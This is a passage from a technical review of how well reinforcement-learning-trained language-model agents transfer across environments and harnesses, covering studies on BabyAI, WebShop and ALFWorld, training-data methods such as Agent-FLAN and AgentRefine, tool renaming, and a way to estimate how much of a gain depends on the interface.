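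In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, agents trained in one environment and then a second scored an average of 2.3 points lower in the second than agents trained there alone. They scored higher in five of the 20 pairs, but the paper describes their scores as matching or exceeding those from training in the second environment alone. Training in another environment first therefore gave little lasting advantage, although the TextCraft score did rise from 80.9 to 86.0 when BabyAI training came first.

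Training order also affected scores in environments the agent had never seen. When trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA, the agent scored 40.6 in TextCraft and 24.1 in ALFWorld. In the reverse order, it scored 25.0 and 14.1. The researchers suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first step before SearchQA's strict checks.

Training on a random mixture of all five environments led to about the same final scores as training in them one after another. Either method suits a developer who knows which environments the agent will work in. Neither result is evidence of transfer to new environments, because every test environment was also a training environment.

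### The BabyAI case

The sharpest loss in the study came from training in BabyAI, the grid world, which cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, and the Fudan researchers suggest that the agent came to depend on this list and could not choose valid actions without it.

Several of their other results count against this explanation. The 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't provide the list at every step either. An agent that trained in WebShop and then in BabyAI scored 86.4 in WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the BabyAI training, so it could evidently still shop without a list. BabyAI training seems to have harmed only the weaker shopping ability of a model that had not yet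 trained in WebShop.

For a project, two Stanford students tested the explanation more directly by training the 3B model in two versions of BabyAI. One version listed the valid actions at every turn, and the other gave only a few fixed examples of the action format in the prompt.

| Test | Untrained | Trained with the list | Trained without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI with the list | 27.3 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
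| BabyAI without the list | 18.8 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| ALFWorld | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ALFWorld with an added list | – | 1.3 | 1.3 |

When the list was removed, the agent trained with it lost 4.8 points and the agent trained without it lost 4.2. If training with the list had created a strong dependence, the first agent should have lost much more than the second.

The students' results do not fully support their conclusion that the interface is not what prevents transfer. They tested the 3B model, which had not shown the WebShop loss in the original study, and they tested it in ALFWorld instead. Its score there was 1.3%, or one game out of 80, so it could hardly fall. They also trained each version only once, and the gain in BabyAI was five points, compared with 25 in the original study. The project is reasonable evidence that an agent can train with a list and still manage without one in the same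 environment, but the 7B model's loss in WebShop remains unexplained.

### A study that found mostly losses

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. They ran each experiment three times.

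The untrained Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had no room to fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other had a supervised warm-up, mostly on expert recordings from SciWorld, with some model-generated attempts at household and shopping tasks. The table shows success rates for the second starting model, with the gain in the training environment in bold:

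| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **+60.6** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **+28.7** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **+35.7** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **+20.2** |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. For the other starting model, training in ALFWorld or Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to about 15. That model had just been trained in WebShop, so part of the drop is ordinary forgetting of recent training.

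All four prompts list the valid actions at every step and ask for the chosen action inside the same pair of tags. The agents still performed worse, so a missing action list or an unfamiliar reply format, the explanation given for BabyAI, can't be the only reason training in one environment harms performance in another.

### State information and planning

Some training environments did less harm than others. Liu, Guan and colleagues link this to two properties, state information and planning complexity. State information is the amount of text the agent has to read at each step, which they measure in characters. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long series of actions, which they measure by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps.

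| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Gain where trained | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training on ALFWorld, which has by far the shortest observations, lowered scores in other environments the most. It also produced the largest gain in its own environment, so the losses elsewhere might simply reflect how much the training changed the model. To check this, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its gain on Sokoban reached 68.4 points. Its average loss in other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than the ALFWorld agent's 6.7. More specialisation seems to increase the losses, but it doesn't account for the whole difference.

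The evidence on planning is weaker. ALFWorld and SciWorld differ by only 1.5 steps, and because failures count as 50 steps, the measure largely reflects how often the starting model fails. With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking. The researchers call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

Surface resemblance between environments did not reliably predict transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve walking between rooms and handling objects, but training on ALFWorld reduced the SciWorld score more than training on shopping or box-pushing tasks did.

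### Adding irrelevant details

To test the role of state information, Liu, Guan and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts. The agent might encounter a rusty fork near the sink in ALFWorld, an advertisement in WebShop, or rubble outside the room in Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

With the warmed-up model, the extra details had the largest effect on the agent trained in WebShop, which scored 25.8 in ALFWorld with them and 17.0 without them. Across both starting models, the details raised 11 of the 15 scores outside the training environment, and the average change over all 15 was 2.8 points. Only one of the 15 scores ended above its level before training, so the method mainly limits losses.

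Liu, Guan and colleagues present this as causal evidence that richer states help an agent generalise. The experiment supports an effect of the added text, but that text was varied as well as long, so the agents may have benefited because they could no longer rely on a fixed observation layout. A comparison with the same amount of unchanging text would help to separate the effect of length from that of variation.

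### Supervised warm-up and explicit reasoning

The supervised warm-up protected the environments it covered and left others more exposed. The next table compares the two starting models before and after the same reinforcement learning:

| Trained in | Tested in | In the warm-up data? | No supervised warm-up | Supervised warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | ALFWorld | yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
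| Sokoban | ALFWorld | yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | no | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | no | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |

A model generated the household and shopping attempts in the warm-up data, and nobody filtered them for success. Mere exposure to an environment's text and commands may therefore help an agent keep its ability there during later training. Before calling an environment held-out, researchers should check whether it appeared in any training stage, including those before the last.

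Explicit reasoning had an even larger effect in some tests. When the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in both training and testing, the warmed-up agent trained in ALFWorld scored 1.0 in WebShop, compared with 30.5 with reasoning. The agent trained from the other starting model scored slightly higher in ALFWorld without reasoning (77.0, against 73.0 with it) but much lower in WebShop (0.8 against 15.2). Testing it only in ALFWorld, where it was trained, would therefore have favoured the version without reasoning. Song and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind in supervised training when they removed the thoughts from AgentBank's recordings.

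Reasoning did not always help, since the agent trained in WebShop scored 12.5 in Sokoban without it and 9.0 with it. Liu, Guan and colleagues do not report scores for the starting models with reasoning turned off, so some of the collapse may come from the ban on reasoning during the test rather than from what the agent learned.

### Why the two studies disagree

WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. After training in ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.7 points in WebShop, while the warmed-up Llama model lost 7.8.

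The choice of model may explain part of this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same mathematics training moved Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. The study did not train agents, but its result is a reason to doubt general rules about transfer that are based on one model family.

The models' starting points also differ. The Qwen models had no prior agent training, so learning to give one clear action per turn could improve their results in any environment. The warmed-up Llama model had already practised this, so it had less to gain from further training and was more at risk of losing skills it had learned. The studies also score WebShop differently, by average reward for Qwen and by success rate for Llama.

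### What changes along with the environment

A new environment mixes at least four changes, each of which can lower a score:

| What changes | From WebShop to ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Interface | `search` and `click` give way to household commands such as `go to` and `take` |
| Background knowledge | knowing about products matters less than knowing where people keep soap |
| Feedback | a page of results gives way to "Nothing happens" after a mistake |
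| Skill | comparing products gives way to searching rooms and keeping track of objects |

In *CAST* (2026), agents train on three games and are then tested on ALFWorld and WebShop with the same turn structure, one action per turn. Only the observations and available actions differ. In *ARISE* (2026), by contrast, both the harness and the tasks changed. The agent trained in Kilo Code and kept its advantage over the base model on a command-line benchmark that used Terminus-2.

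*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) isolates the effect of background knowledge by comparing search agents on two matching sets of questions, one about the real world and one about a fictional copy of it. Training on real-world data preserved or widened the gap between the two scores, while training in fictional worlds closed it. An agent trained on real facts may therefore improve partly by relying on what it remembers, which does not help it answer questions about a fictional world.

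How well gains transfer to another environment seems to depend a great deal on whether it requires similar skills. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the two largest transfers among six environments were between a pair that both involve haggling over a price. Training in the first raised the score in the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the second raised the score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports average gains of 0.63 on new optimisation problems, but only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems that called for a different kind of decision or limited how much the agent could probe.

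For these reasons, a small gain in other environments does not show that the gain in the training environment was interface memorisation. An agent that learned only to compare prices and select the right size in WebShop would keep its whole gain if the commands were renamed, but would gain nothing in a crafting game. An agent that had only memorised `click` would also gain nothing in the crafting game.

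Gains in other environments don't show how much of an agent's improvement came from familiarity with the interface. An agent that learned only to write one well-formed action per reply might improve in every environment with the same layout, without getting better at any of the tasks. The WebShop agent gained 57.9 points in the shop and 4.75 elsewhere, but this doesn't mean that 92% of its gain in the shop was familiarity with the interface. To measure that share, researchers would have to change the commands in the shop itself, as they did in other domains in the experiments with altered tool schemas.

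### Larger models and more environments

Other 2026 studies found stronger transfer, though under quite different conditions. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in a simulated customer-support department with 23 tools. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, its success rate on new tasks in that environment rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5 points on part of the function-calling test BFCL, 7.4 on τ²-bench's retail tasks, and 6.8 on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with many software tools.

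These outside gains are 40% to 65% as large as the gain in the training environment, compared with about 8% for Qwen2.5-7B in the Fudan study. The percentages are higher partly because GLM 4.6 gained much less in its training environment than Qwen2.5-7B did. The retail test also involves customer service, so it requires some of the same skills as the training environment. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data and has an interest in showing that good environments produce general agents.

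The same company's next study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), is a better test of distant transfer. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office and computer tasks that included no software engineering. They started with 3,000 recordings of another model's successful attempts, then used reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
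| New tasks of the same kind | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs and features) | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| τ²-bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

The largest gain outside the training environment was on Toolathlon, which shares some tool schemas with the training tasks, so familiarity may have helped there. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent tested its code more often, a habit that is useful whatever the commands are called. On 731 tasks from that benchmark, the share of attempts in which the agent ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112. However, the results come from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues did not measure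 how much the supervised and reinforcement stages each contributed.

Smaller models can also benefit from a wider range of environments. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 different tools. As they increased the number of training environments from zero to the full set, the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the steepest improvement up to about 500 environments. Half of the total gain came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. Training again combined supervised learning, on 40,000 recordings from a stronger model, with reinforcement learning.

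*SEAL* (2026) offers a more direct comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. Standard training of Qwen2.5 models on one function-calling benchmark changed their average scores on unfamiliar tools by about one point. When the learning environment changed along with the agent, the gains were 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. Each condition was run only once.

As in training, most of these broader tests give the agent a tool schema and require a structured call, so the general format stays familiar while the tools change. But memorising two or three names helps little when an agent trains on almost 20,000 tools, which gives it a much stronger incentive to read the schema each time.

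## Training data designed to weaken dependence on one format

An agent trained on recordings from one shop or one household has little need to read the list of actions. Several groups have tried to improve the training data by rewriting the format of the recordings, adding mistakes and corrections, mixing recordings from several interfaces, and varying the tool names.

Most of these methods improved scores on new tasks. There is less evidence that they weaken dependence on a familiar interface, because few of the researchers changed the interface of an environment their agent had trained in.

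### Agent-FLAN: recordings rewritten as conversation

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, made an early attempt to separate an agent's reasoning from the format of its replies. They had noticed that when a model trains on ReAct recordings, its loss on the format quickly falls to 0.04 while its loss on the content is still 0.54. The model learns the layout long before it learns what to write in it. Their method has six steps:

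1. Start with 1,836 trajectories from AgentInstruct, the data behind AgentLM, and 22,867 from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use examples.
2. Replace ReAct's labelled fields with ordinary conversation. In the paper's example, one block contains a thought about finding papers on AI, the tool name `ArxivTool.search_paper` and a query in JSON. The rewritten version spreads these over several turns, with added messages that prompt the model for the next part but don't count towards the loss.
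3. Sort the replies by skill and keep more of the difficult ones. Reasoning, choosing a tool and filling in its arguments receive weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.75.
4. Keep 10% of the data in ReAct format and add 2,000 examples that request a particular format, so that the model can still produce one when asked.
5. Add negative examples, in which the right response is to use no tool. For these, GPT-3.5 answered 761 ToolBench requests without tools, and half of the requests then received a list of irrelevant tools. In one example, a blogger asks for cryptocurrency prices, and the model explains that it has no live data.
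6. Train Llama 2 for one pass on equal parts of this data and general conversations.

The table compares versions of Llama-2-7B. T-Eval tests tool use step by step. Agent-H, which Chen and colleagues built, tests whether a model avoids tools and tool-style labels when it should give a plain answer.

| Training | Held-in score | HotpotQA | SciWorld | WebArena | T-Eval | Agent-H | Held-out average |
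|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 22.6 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 27.4 | 78.7 | 27.2 |
| AgentLM | 1.96 | 22.3 | 13.7 | 0.7 | 41.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| AgentTuning's method, as much data as Agent-FLAN | 1.89 | 25.4 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 61.8 | 84.5 | 38.2 |
| Agent-FLAN | 2.01 | 28.5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 66.0 | 89.1 | 41.7 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where Agent-FLAN leads by 3.5 points on held-out tasks. The retrained version of AgentLM's method beats AgentLM itself by more, 6.5 points, probably because of the added ToolBench data.

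Rewriting the recordings as conversation raised T-Eval from 61.8 to 64.9 and HotpotQA from 25.4 to 27.9. It also nearly doubled the training text, from 19.2 to 37.3 million tokens. But the weighted mixture in step 3 reached 66.3 on T-Eval and 28.5 on HotpotQA with 18.1 million tokens, so extra text doesn't explain the gain. Halving the examples about format raised T-Eval by one point, while halving the reasoning examples lowered it by 1.1. The negative examples raised Agent-H from 84.5 to 89.1 and had almost no effect on T-Eval.

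Agent-H can detect one kind of interface dependence, because a model fails the test if it writes `Thought:` or `Action:` in answer to an ordinary question. The other tests can't isolate this dependence. The rewriting doesn't change the tool names, so a model can still memorise names such as `click`.

### Agent-FLAN under new action names

Gu and colleagues later included Agent-FLAN in their renaming test of AgentBench:

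| Environment | Agent-FLAN: original | Synonyms | Symbols | AgentLM-7B: original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Database | 28.3 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 27.0 |
| Web browsing | 8.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Operating system | 6.3 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Knowledge graph | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.3 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
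| Household | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Agent-FLAN's average change was under three points in five of the six environments. Gu and colleagues note that this fits Agent-FLAN's aim of separating format from reasoning, but they call the link correlational because they did not test its design choices separately.

The scores are weak evidence that Agent-FLAN's training data reduced its dependence on one format. Agent-FLAN started at or near zero in the household and knowledge graph environments, so its scores there could barely fall. In the database environment, neither its score nor AgentLM-7B's fell. WebShop is the only environment where Agent-FLAN started with a high score, and that score fell by 85% on average. Agent-FLAN kept more of its score than AgentLM-7B did when the new names were synonyms, so the rewritten data may have helped a little.

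The scores were surprisingly low even before any renaming. AgentLM-7B solved only 5% of household tasks in this test, compared with 84% in its developers' test. An unplanned difference between the two prompts is one possible cause.

### AgentRefine: mistakes and corrections

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama 3 on Agent-FLAN's data and looked at how it failed in new environments. In SciWorld, the agent searched for drawers and countertops and wrote `go to` commands, all of which belong to ALFWorld. When a command failed, the agent often repeated the mistake.

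Fu and colleagues concluded that an agent needs practice in correcting itself, and in many different environments. They had GPT-4o invent both:

1. GPT-4o receives a short description of a fictional person and writes a game script to match, with places, objects, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has a pattern that valid commands must follow. The script also includes irrelevant places and objects to make mistakes likely.
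2. GPT-4o then plays both the game master and the player. The master describes what the player sees and marks invalid commands, actions in the wrong place and pointless steps.
3. A program checks the commands against the patterns and checks that the player reached the goal. If the attempt has fewer than two corrected mistakes, GPT-4o writes it again.
4. A base model trains on 32,000 of these trajectories, but the training objective leaves out the player's mistaken turns.

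The objective is:

J(θ) = E[sum over turns i of 1(Aᵢ) × log π_θ(Tᵢ, Aᵢ | everything before turn i)]

Tᵢ and Aᵢ are the thought and action in turn i, and 1(Aᵢ) is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a mistaken one. Suppose the player tries a locked door, reads that it is locked and fetches the key. All of this is in the model's input, but the model learns to write only the step that fetches the key.

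In a smaller experiment with 8,000 trajectories, training on the mistaken turns as well as the correct ones cut success from 48.5% to 29.9% in ALFWorld and from 37.1% to 23.2% in BabyAI. GPT-4o's marking of mistakes was fairly reliable, as human annotators agreed with it on 94% of the turns it marked as right and 82% of those it marked as wrong.

The next table gives success rates for models based on Llama-3-8B. Bold marks environments in the training data. PDDL is a set of planning games, and Jericho is a set of long text adventures.

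| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on AgentGym's data | **61.9** | **47.3** | **18.9** | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Trained on Agent-FLAN's data | **67.2** | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

AgentRefine beat Agent-FLAN in all four environments that were new to both. Its lead over Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct was much smaller, with success rates of 23.7% and 22.7% across those environments, weighted by the number of tasks. Meta's 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model did better than AgentRefine in all four, including by 42.2% to 17.7% in SciWorld. The comparison with Meta's models is demanding because AgentRefine starts from a base model without Meta's instruction training. However, Fu and colleagues reported the saved version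 with the best average results, which may make their scores slightly too high.

### Four small changes to household commands

These results combine new tasks with new commands, so they can't isolate interface dependence. For that, Fu and colleagues changed the commands in ALFWorld and adjusted the environment to accept the new forms:

| Version of ALFWorld | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
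|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| `clean`, `cool` and `heat` take `using` instead of `with` | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| `go to` becomes `move to` | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| `take ... from ...` becomes `from ... take ...` | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| No space between an object's name and number | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
| Average change | −1.5 | −24.4 | −29.0 | +5.6 |

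(The averages published in the paper also include a fifth condition, in which Fu and colleagues removed familiar environments from the training data and retrained the models. That changes the training rather than the interface.)

The test is good evidence that agents trained in ALFWorld depended on its exact commands. Replacing one short word in three commands lowered the Agent-FLAN model's score by 46 points. The test also shows the problem in a different base model from AgentLM's, and it came a year before Gu and colleagues' renaming test.

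The result is much weaker evidence for AgentRefine's method. AgentRefine had never trained in ALFWorld, so it had no ALFWorld commands to memorise, and the untrained Llama model was also steady when the commands changed. A fairer test would add recordings of household tasks, including mistakes and corrections, to AgentRefine's training data and then change the commands.

Fu and colleagues' ablation also suggests that the agent's consistent performance across versions did not come from the corrections. A model trained on 8,000 trajectories without corrections averaged 48.8% over the original and four altered versions, compared with 48.5% for one trained with them. The corrections did help elsewhere, for example by raising success in PDDL from 11.7% to 21.7%.

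The amount of data made more difference. With 4,000 trajectories, success fell from 36.6% on the original version to 13.4% on the version without spaces. Since every script has its own list of actions, more trajectories also mean more interfaces. Gu and colleagues suggest splitting long recordings into shorter ones that focus on fewer tools, but they haven't tested this.

*Agent World Model* (2026) builds 1,000 invented environments as working programs with databases, so code rather than a language model determines the result of each action. It trains agents in them by reinforcement learning and reports strong results on three benchmarks not used in training. Memorised benchmark commands can't explain those results. But the agents also faced new tasks, so the results don't show how well they would perform if only the names of their training tools changed.

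### One format for many datasets

The Agent Data Protocol seems to do the opposite, since it puts all its datasets into one common format before converting them for the test harness. That format has three kinds of action (tool calls, code and messages) and two kinds of observation (text and web pages). A visit to a website, for example, becomes a call to `goto` with the address as its argument. Each harness needs its own version of the data, because OpenHands runs Python code and browses the web, while SWE-agent uses shell commands and file operations.

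The resulting data covers more tasks but fewer interfaces. This helps a developer who has already chosen a harness, but it reduces the variety of interfaces that might have taught the model to read its instructions.

The benefit of the wider range of tasks is clear in comparisons that Song, Ramaneti and colleagues made within one harness:

| Test | Model | One or two datasets | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
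| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B | 11.0 (SWE-smith) | 16.6 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 (Go-Browse) | 20.1 |
| AgentBench, operating system | Qwen3-8B | 21.5 (AgentInstruct) | 25.7 |
| GAIA (research questions) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6 (AgentInstruct) | 9.1 |

The untrained model scored 7.3% on GAIA, so training on AgentInstruct alone removed most of an ability that the mixture preserved. Both versions of each model were trained in the test's harness, so a closer match with the interface can't explain the mixture's lead, although more data might.

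The harness stayed the same, so none of these evaluations could detect interface dependence. A researcher could test for it by using the project's conversion scripts to train an agent on two harnesses and then testing it on a third.

### Recordings from several harnesses

Some developers have begun to deliberately mix harnesses in training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of software-engineering trajectories from OpenHands, OpenCode, Mini-SWE-Agent and similar frameworks to the training data for two models. The developers kept each framework's methods, such as how it shortens a long history or hands work to a second agent. They report that this variety improved generalisation in internal evaluations.

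*Orchard* (2026) reports that its agents did much better in the harness they trained in than in others, and concludes that training on several harnesses is necessary. Transfer was slightly better from OpenHands, which has richer tools, to the simpler mini-swe-agent than in the other direction.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares two Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking agents trained on the same tasks. One was trained only in the ZeroClaw harness, and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex.

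| Gain over the untrained model | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in ZeroClaw only | +3.3 | +4.6 |
| Trained in all three harnesses | +9.5 | +20.3 |

The first agent was not trained in OpenClaw or Codex, so its gains there are evidence of real transfer. Those gains are only about a third and a quarter as large, respectively, as those of the second agent, which was trained in both harnesses. Because of that training, the second agent's larger gains don't show that variety teaches an agent to adapt. A test in a fourth harness could show whether it does.

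In *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned model's success rate varied more across harnesses than any untrained model's did, which suggests that training creates much of the dependence. But untrained models may also vary less because their scores are lower. *DCAS* reports that training on recordings with explicit planning helped agents even in harnesses they had never seen. It compares those agents with untrained models, though, so part of the gain may come from seeing successful solutions to similar tasks.

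All three comparisons can reveal dependence on a harness, but they can't show that action names cause it, because harnesses also differ in how they manage turns and long histories.

### Names without information

*Hammer* (2024) takes a more direct approach. During training, it replaces the names of functions and their arguments with random strings, so that the model has to choose a tool by its description. Zhou and colleagues train on tool-use recordings with many kinds of disturbance. They borrow this similar idea from robotics, where developers vary textures, weights and friction in a simulator so that the robot is less likely to meet real conditions unlike those it trained on.

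Tajdini and colleagues argue that variety alone is not enough. If training scores each version of an interface separately, the model can learn a different shortcut for each one. Their method also compares the model's choices between versions:

1. Give every tool and argument a neutral name, so that `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. The descriptions stay the same.
2. Make a second version in which each tool has a worse twin, such as one marked as slower or deprecated. Then renumber and shuffle all the tools.
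3. Train the model by reinforcement learning to make correct calls in both versions.
4. Add a penalty when the model gives equivalent tools different probabilities in the two versions.

The penalty is the KL divergence, the sum over all tools of p × log(p ÷ q), where q is a tool's probability in the neutral version, the reference, and p is its probability in the changed version. If the model gives two tools probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the neutral version but 0.6 and 0.4 in the changed one, the penalty is 0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.31. The penalty is zero when the probabilities are the same in both versions.

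When the agent is in use, an adapter gives the real tools neutral names and translates the agent's calls back.

Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on 2,501 requests from BFCL, with 13 kinds of alteration that they had left out of training. In the hardest ones, a cheaper or faster tool appears under a new name, and the familiar name belongs to the worse tool. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

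| Training and names | Original tools | Typos and distracting tools | Better tool, user asks for it | Better tool, user states no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, original names | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Same model with the adapter | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 |
| Varied interfaces, with the adapter | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| Varied interfaces and penalty, with the adapter | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 |

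The average across the three altered groups rose from 40.6% to 56.1%. The adapter accounts for 8.9 points of that gain, varied training for 4.7 and the penalty for 1.9. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the penalty's contribution is uncertain.

This evaluation is much better suited to detecting interface dependence than the earlier ones, but the alterations are not entirely new to the agent. Some of the twins in training are described as slower, and the 3B model improved most at choosing faster tools. When the user stated no preference, training with varied interfaces and the penalty added 14.0 points for faster tools and only 3.6 for cheaper ones. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained 22.5 points for faster tools and 18.9 for cheaper ones, so its improvement generalized more broadly. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, by contrast, supervised training on varied schemas barely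 helped with new kinds of change.

The method did less well in long conversations. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.3 after this training and 66.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the tools changed, the score of the model trained with this method dropped less, but it was still lower than the other model's on every altered version.

The clearest evidence that training can remove dependence on names comes from WebShop, because AgentLM-7B had trained in that shop and the test changed only the names. Tajdini and colleagues trained a copy of the released model to make the same choices as the original under neutral names and new sets of such names, without new demonstrations. In the renaming tests, this training restored almost all the reward the agent had lost under `find` and `press`. With the adapter, the copy scored 81.0, about five points more than the original model.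 It still needs the adapter in a shop with misleading names.

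## Working out how much of a reported gain survives

A rough estimate of how much of an agent's improvement depends on the interface is the trained model's gain over the base model with the original action names, minus its gain when both models are tested with new names. Gu and colleagues published the four scores needed to calculate this for ten AgentGym environments.

### Two gains and the difference between them

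The matched gain is the trained model's score minus the base model's score on the original interface. The rewritten-interface gain is the same difference after an interface rewrite. Subtracting one from the other gives the part of the gain that depends on the interface:

matched gain = trained (original) − base (original)

rewritten-interface gain = trained (rewritten) − base (rewritten)

interface-dependent part = matched gain − rewritten-interface gain

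Each rewritten score below is the average of the scores on the synonym and symbol versions. In SciWorld, for example, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 86.2 with the original names, 67.1 with synonyms and 59.5 with symbols, so its rewritten score is 63.3. The other rows use the same calculation with unrounded scores.

| Model and environment | Base: original → rewritten | Trained: original → rewritten | Matched gain | Rewritten-interface gain | Interface-dependent part |
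|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 10.8 → 13.9 | 86.4 → 82.6 | 75.7 | 68.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciWorld | 60.1 → 53.0 | 86.2 → 63.3 | 26.1 | 10.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemma3-12B, ALFWorld | 22.5 → 26.0 | 46.0 → 22.3 | 23.5 | −3.8 | 27.3 |

About 91% of the gain survives in WebShop, 39% in SciWorld and none in ALFWorld. Testing Gemma3-12B only on the original household commands would show that training had doubled its success rate. The ALFWorld figure is an average over two rewrites of those commands. The trained model led its base by 6.5 points with synonyms and trailed it by 14 with symbols.

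The interface-dependent part of the gain includes memorisation and anything else that changes the gap between the two models when the actions are renamed, such as a base model's trouble with the original names. The surviving part includes skill at the task and whatever the agent gained from familiarity with the ReAct layout and the page format, since renaming the actions doesn't change those.

### Why the trained model's drop is not enough

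It is tempting to look only at how far the trained model's score falls. But the same subtraction can be written another way:

interface-dependent part = trained model's drop − base model's drop

In TextCraft, the trained and untrained versions of Gemma3-4B each lost 8.5 points when the actions changed names. Training added 12 points both before and after the change, so the whole gain survived. The trained model's drop alone would have looked like a sign of dependence on the original names.

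Looking only at the trained model's scores can also overstate how much of a gain survives. In BabyAI, the trained Qwen3-8B scored two points higher with the new names than with the old ones, but the untrained model scored 18 points higher, so the gain from training shrank from 33.0 points to 17.2. The original names evidently suited the untrained model badly, and training partly fixed a problem that new names would also have fixed.

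The same arithmetic works for a change of harness. *DCAS* includes SWE-bench Verified scores for SWE-Lego, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on recordings from the OpenHands harness, and for Qwen3-32B itself:

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Gain | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |

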